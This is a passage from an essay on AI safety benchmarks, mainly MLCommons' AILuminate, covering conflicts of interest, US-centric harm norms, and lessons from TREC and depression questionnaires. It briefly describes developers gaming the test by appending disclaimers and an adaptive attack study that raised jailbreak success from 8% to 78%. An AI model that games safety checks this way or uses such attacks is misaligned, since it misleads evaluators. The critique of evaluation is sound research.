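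Funding can also conflict with independence, since the companies with the most money to spend on safety tests also sell the models. Employees of Google and Meta co-wrote the AILuminate paper, and MLCommons grades both companies' models. Their involvement isn't evidence of favouritism, and technical help from developers is useful. But outsiders can't fully check the grades while the official prompts and the judges are secret.

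### Risks of a single standard

A common standard can spread one culture's view of harm. Ghosh and colleagues write that their global team wrote the prompts and guidelines in American English and in line with US norms, without a period for public comment. Their hate category allows responses that demean or even dehumanise people for their political affiliation. Most of the hateful German tweets in *HateDay* were political, so a model that readily wrote such tweets could still get a top grade for hate.

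MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* acknowledges that benchmarks built for English leave significant gaps. As a trial, MLCommons commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech to work with social workers, psychologists and journalists to develop 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Better local prompts will help, but they won't change the grades much if judges still apply the American rules to the responses.

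Developers can also train their models to pass a common test. AILuminate's secret prompts make this harder, and MLCommons keeps more in reserve. But the practice and official sets are random samples from the same pool, so a model trained on one could do well on the other and still fail when people phrase their requests differently. Some rules are also easy to satisfy. Advice about medicines passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, whether or not it is correct, so a developer could improve its grade by adding "consult a doctor" to every answer, even dangerous ones.

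A fixed test also gives a poor idea of what a determined attacker could do. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

If everyone uses the same tool, its errors and its closure affect everyone, as happened with Perspective API. Keeping a few independent tests alongside the common one would reduce this risk. Researchers would have to duplicate some work, but they could check whether a surprising result comes from the models or from the test.

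### What happened in other fields

Research on search engines consolidated early. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started TREC, a yearly series of shared tests. Teams run their search systems on the same documents and questions, and assessors judge a pool of the top results from every system.

TREC faced the same doubt as hate speech research, because people disagree about which documents are relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) had different assessors judge the same documents. Two assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them found relevant. Yet the retrieval systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever assessor's judgments she used. A shared test can therefore give stable rankings without perfect agreement on labels. Safety researchers can't assume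 their rankings would be as stable, since some judges are harsher on one model than on another, but they could run the same check.

A shared test was not enough to make progress cumulative, though. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, examined a decade of papers that used TREC collections. Dozens reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little sign that search systems had got better overall. Researchers could have compared results over time but rarely did. Instead, they compared their methods with weak older ones, often worse than the median system from the original TREC tests.

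The many questionnaires psychologists use to measure depression are a closer parallel to harm datasets. Fried (2017), in *The 52 Symptoms of Major Depression*, compared seven common ones and found that they covered 52 different symptoms, 40% of which appeared in only one questionnaire. Two studies of depression could therefore measure different things, much as two hate speech datasets can.

Some psychologists responded by linking questionnaires, which means putting their scores on a common scale. Choi, Schalet and colleagues (2014) linked three popular depression questionnaires in *Establishing a Common Metric for Depressive Symptoms*, using answers from people who were given more than one questionnaire. Clinics could keep the questionnaire they knew and convert its scores. The conversion works better for comparing groups than for individual patients, and it can't provide information about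 symptoms that a questionnaire never asked about.

Funders of mental health research tried a stronger remedy in 2020, when Wellcome and the US National Institute of Mental Health announced that researchers they fund would have to use certain common questionnaires, including one for depression. Patalay and Fried (2021), in *Prescribing Measures*, warned that this could entrench questionnaires with known weaknesses and discourage work on better ones. Researchers could still add other measures, but participants would then have more questions to answer. A similar rule for harm datasets could require each new team to label a small set of shared posts, or run a few shared prompts, alongside whatever else it wanted to study.
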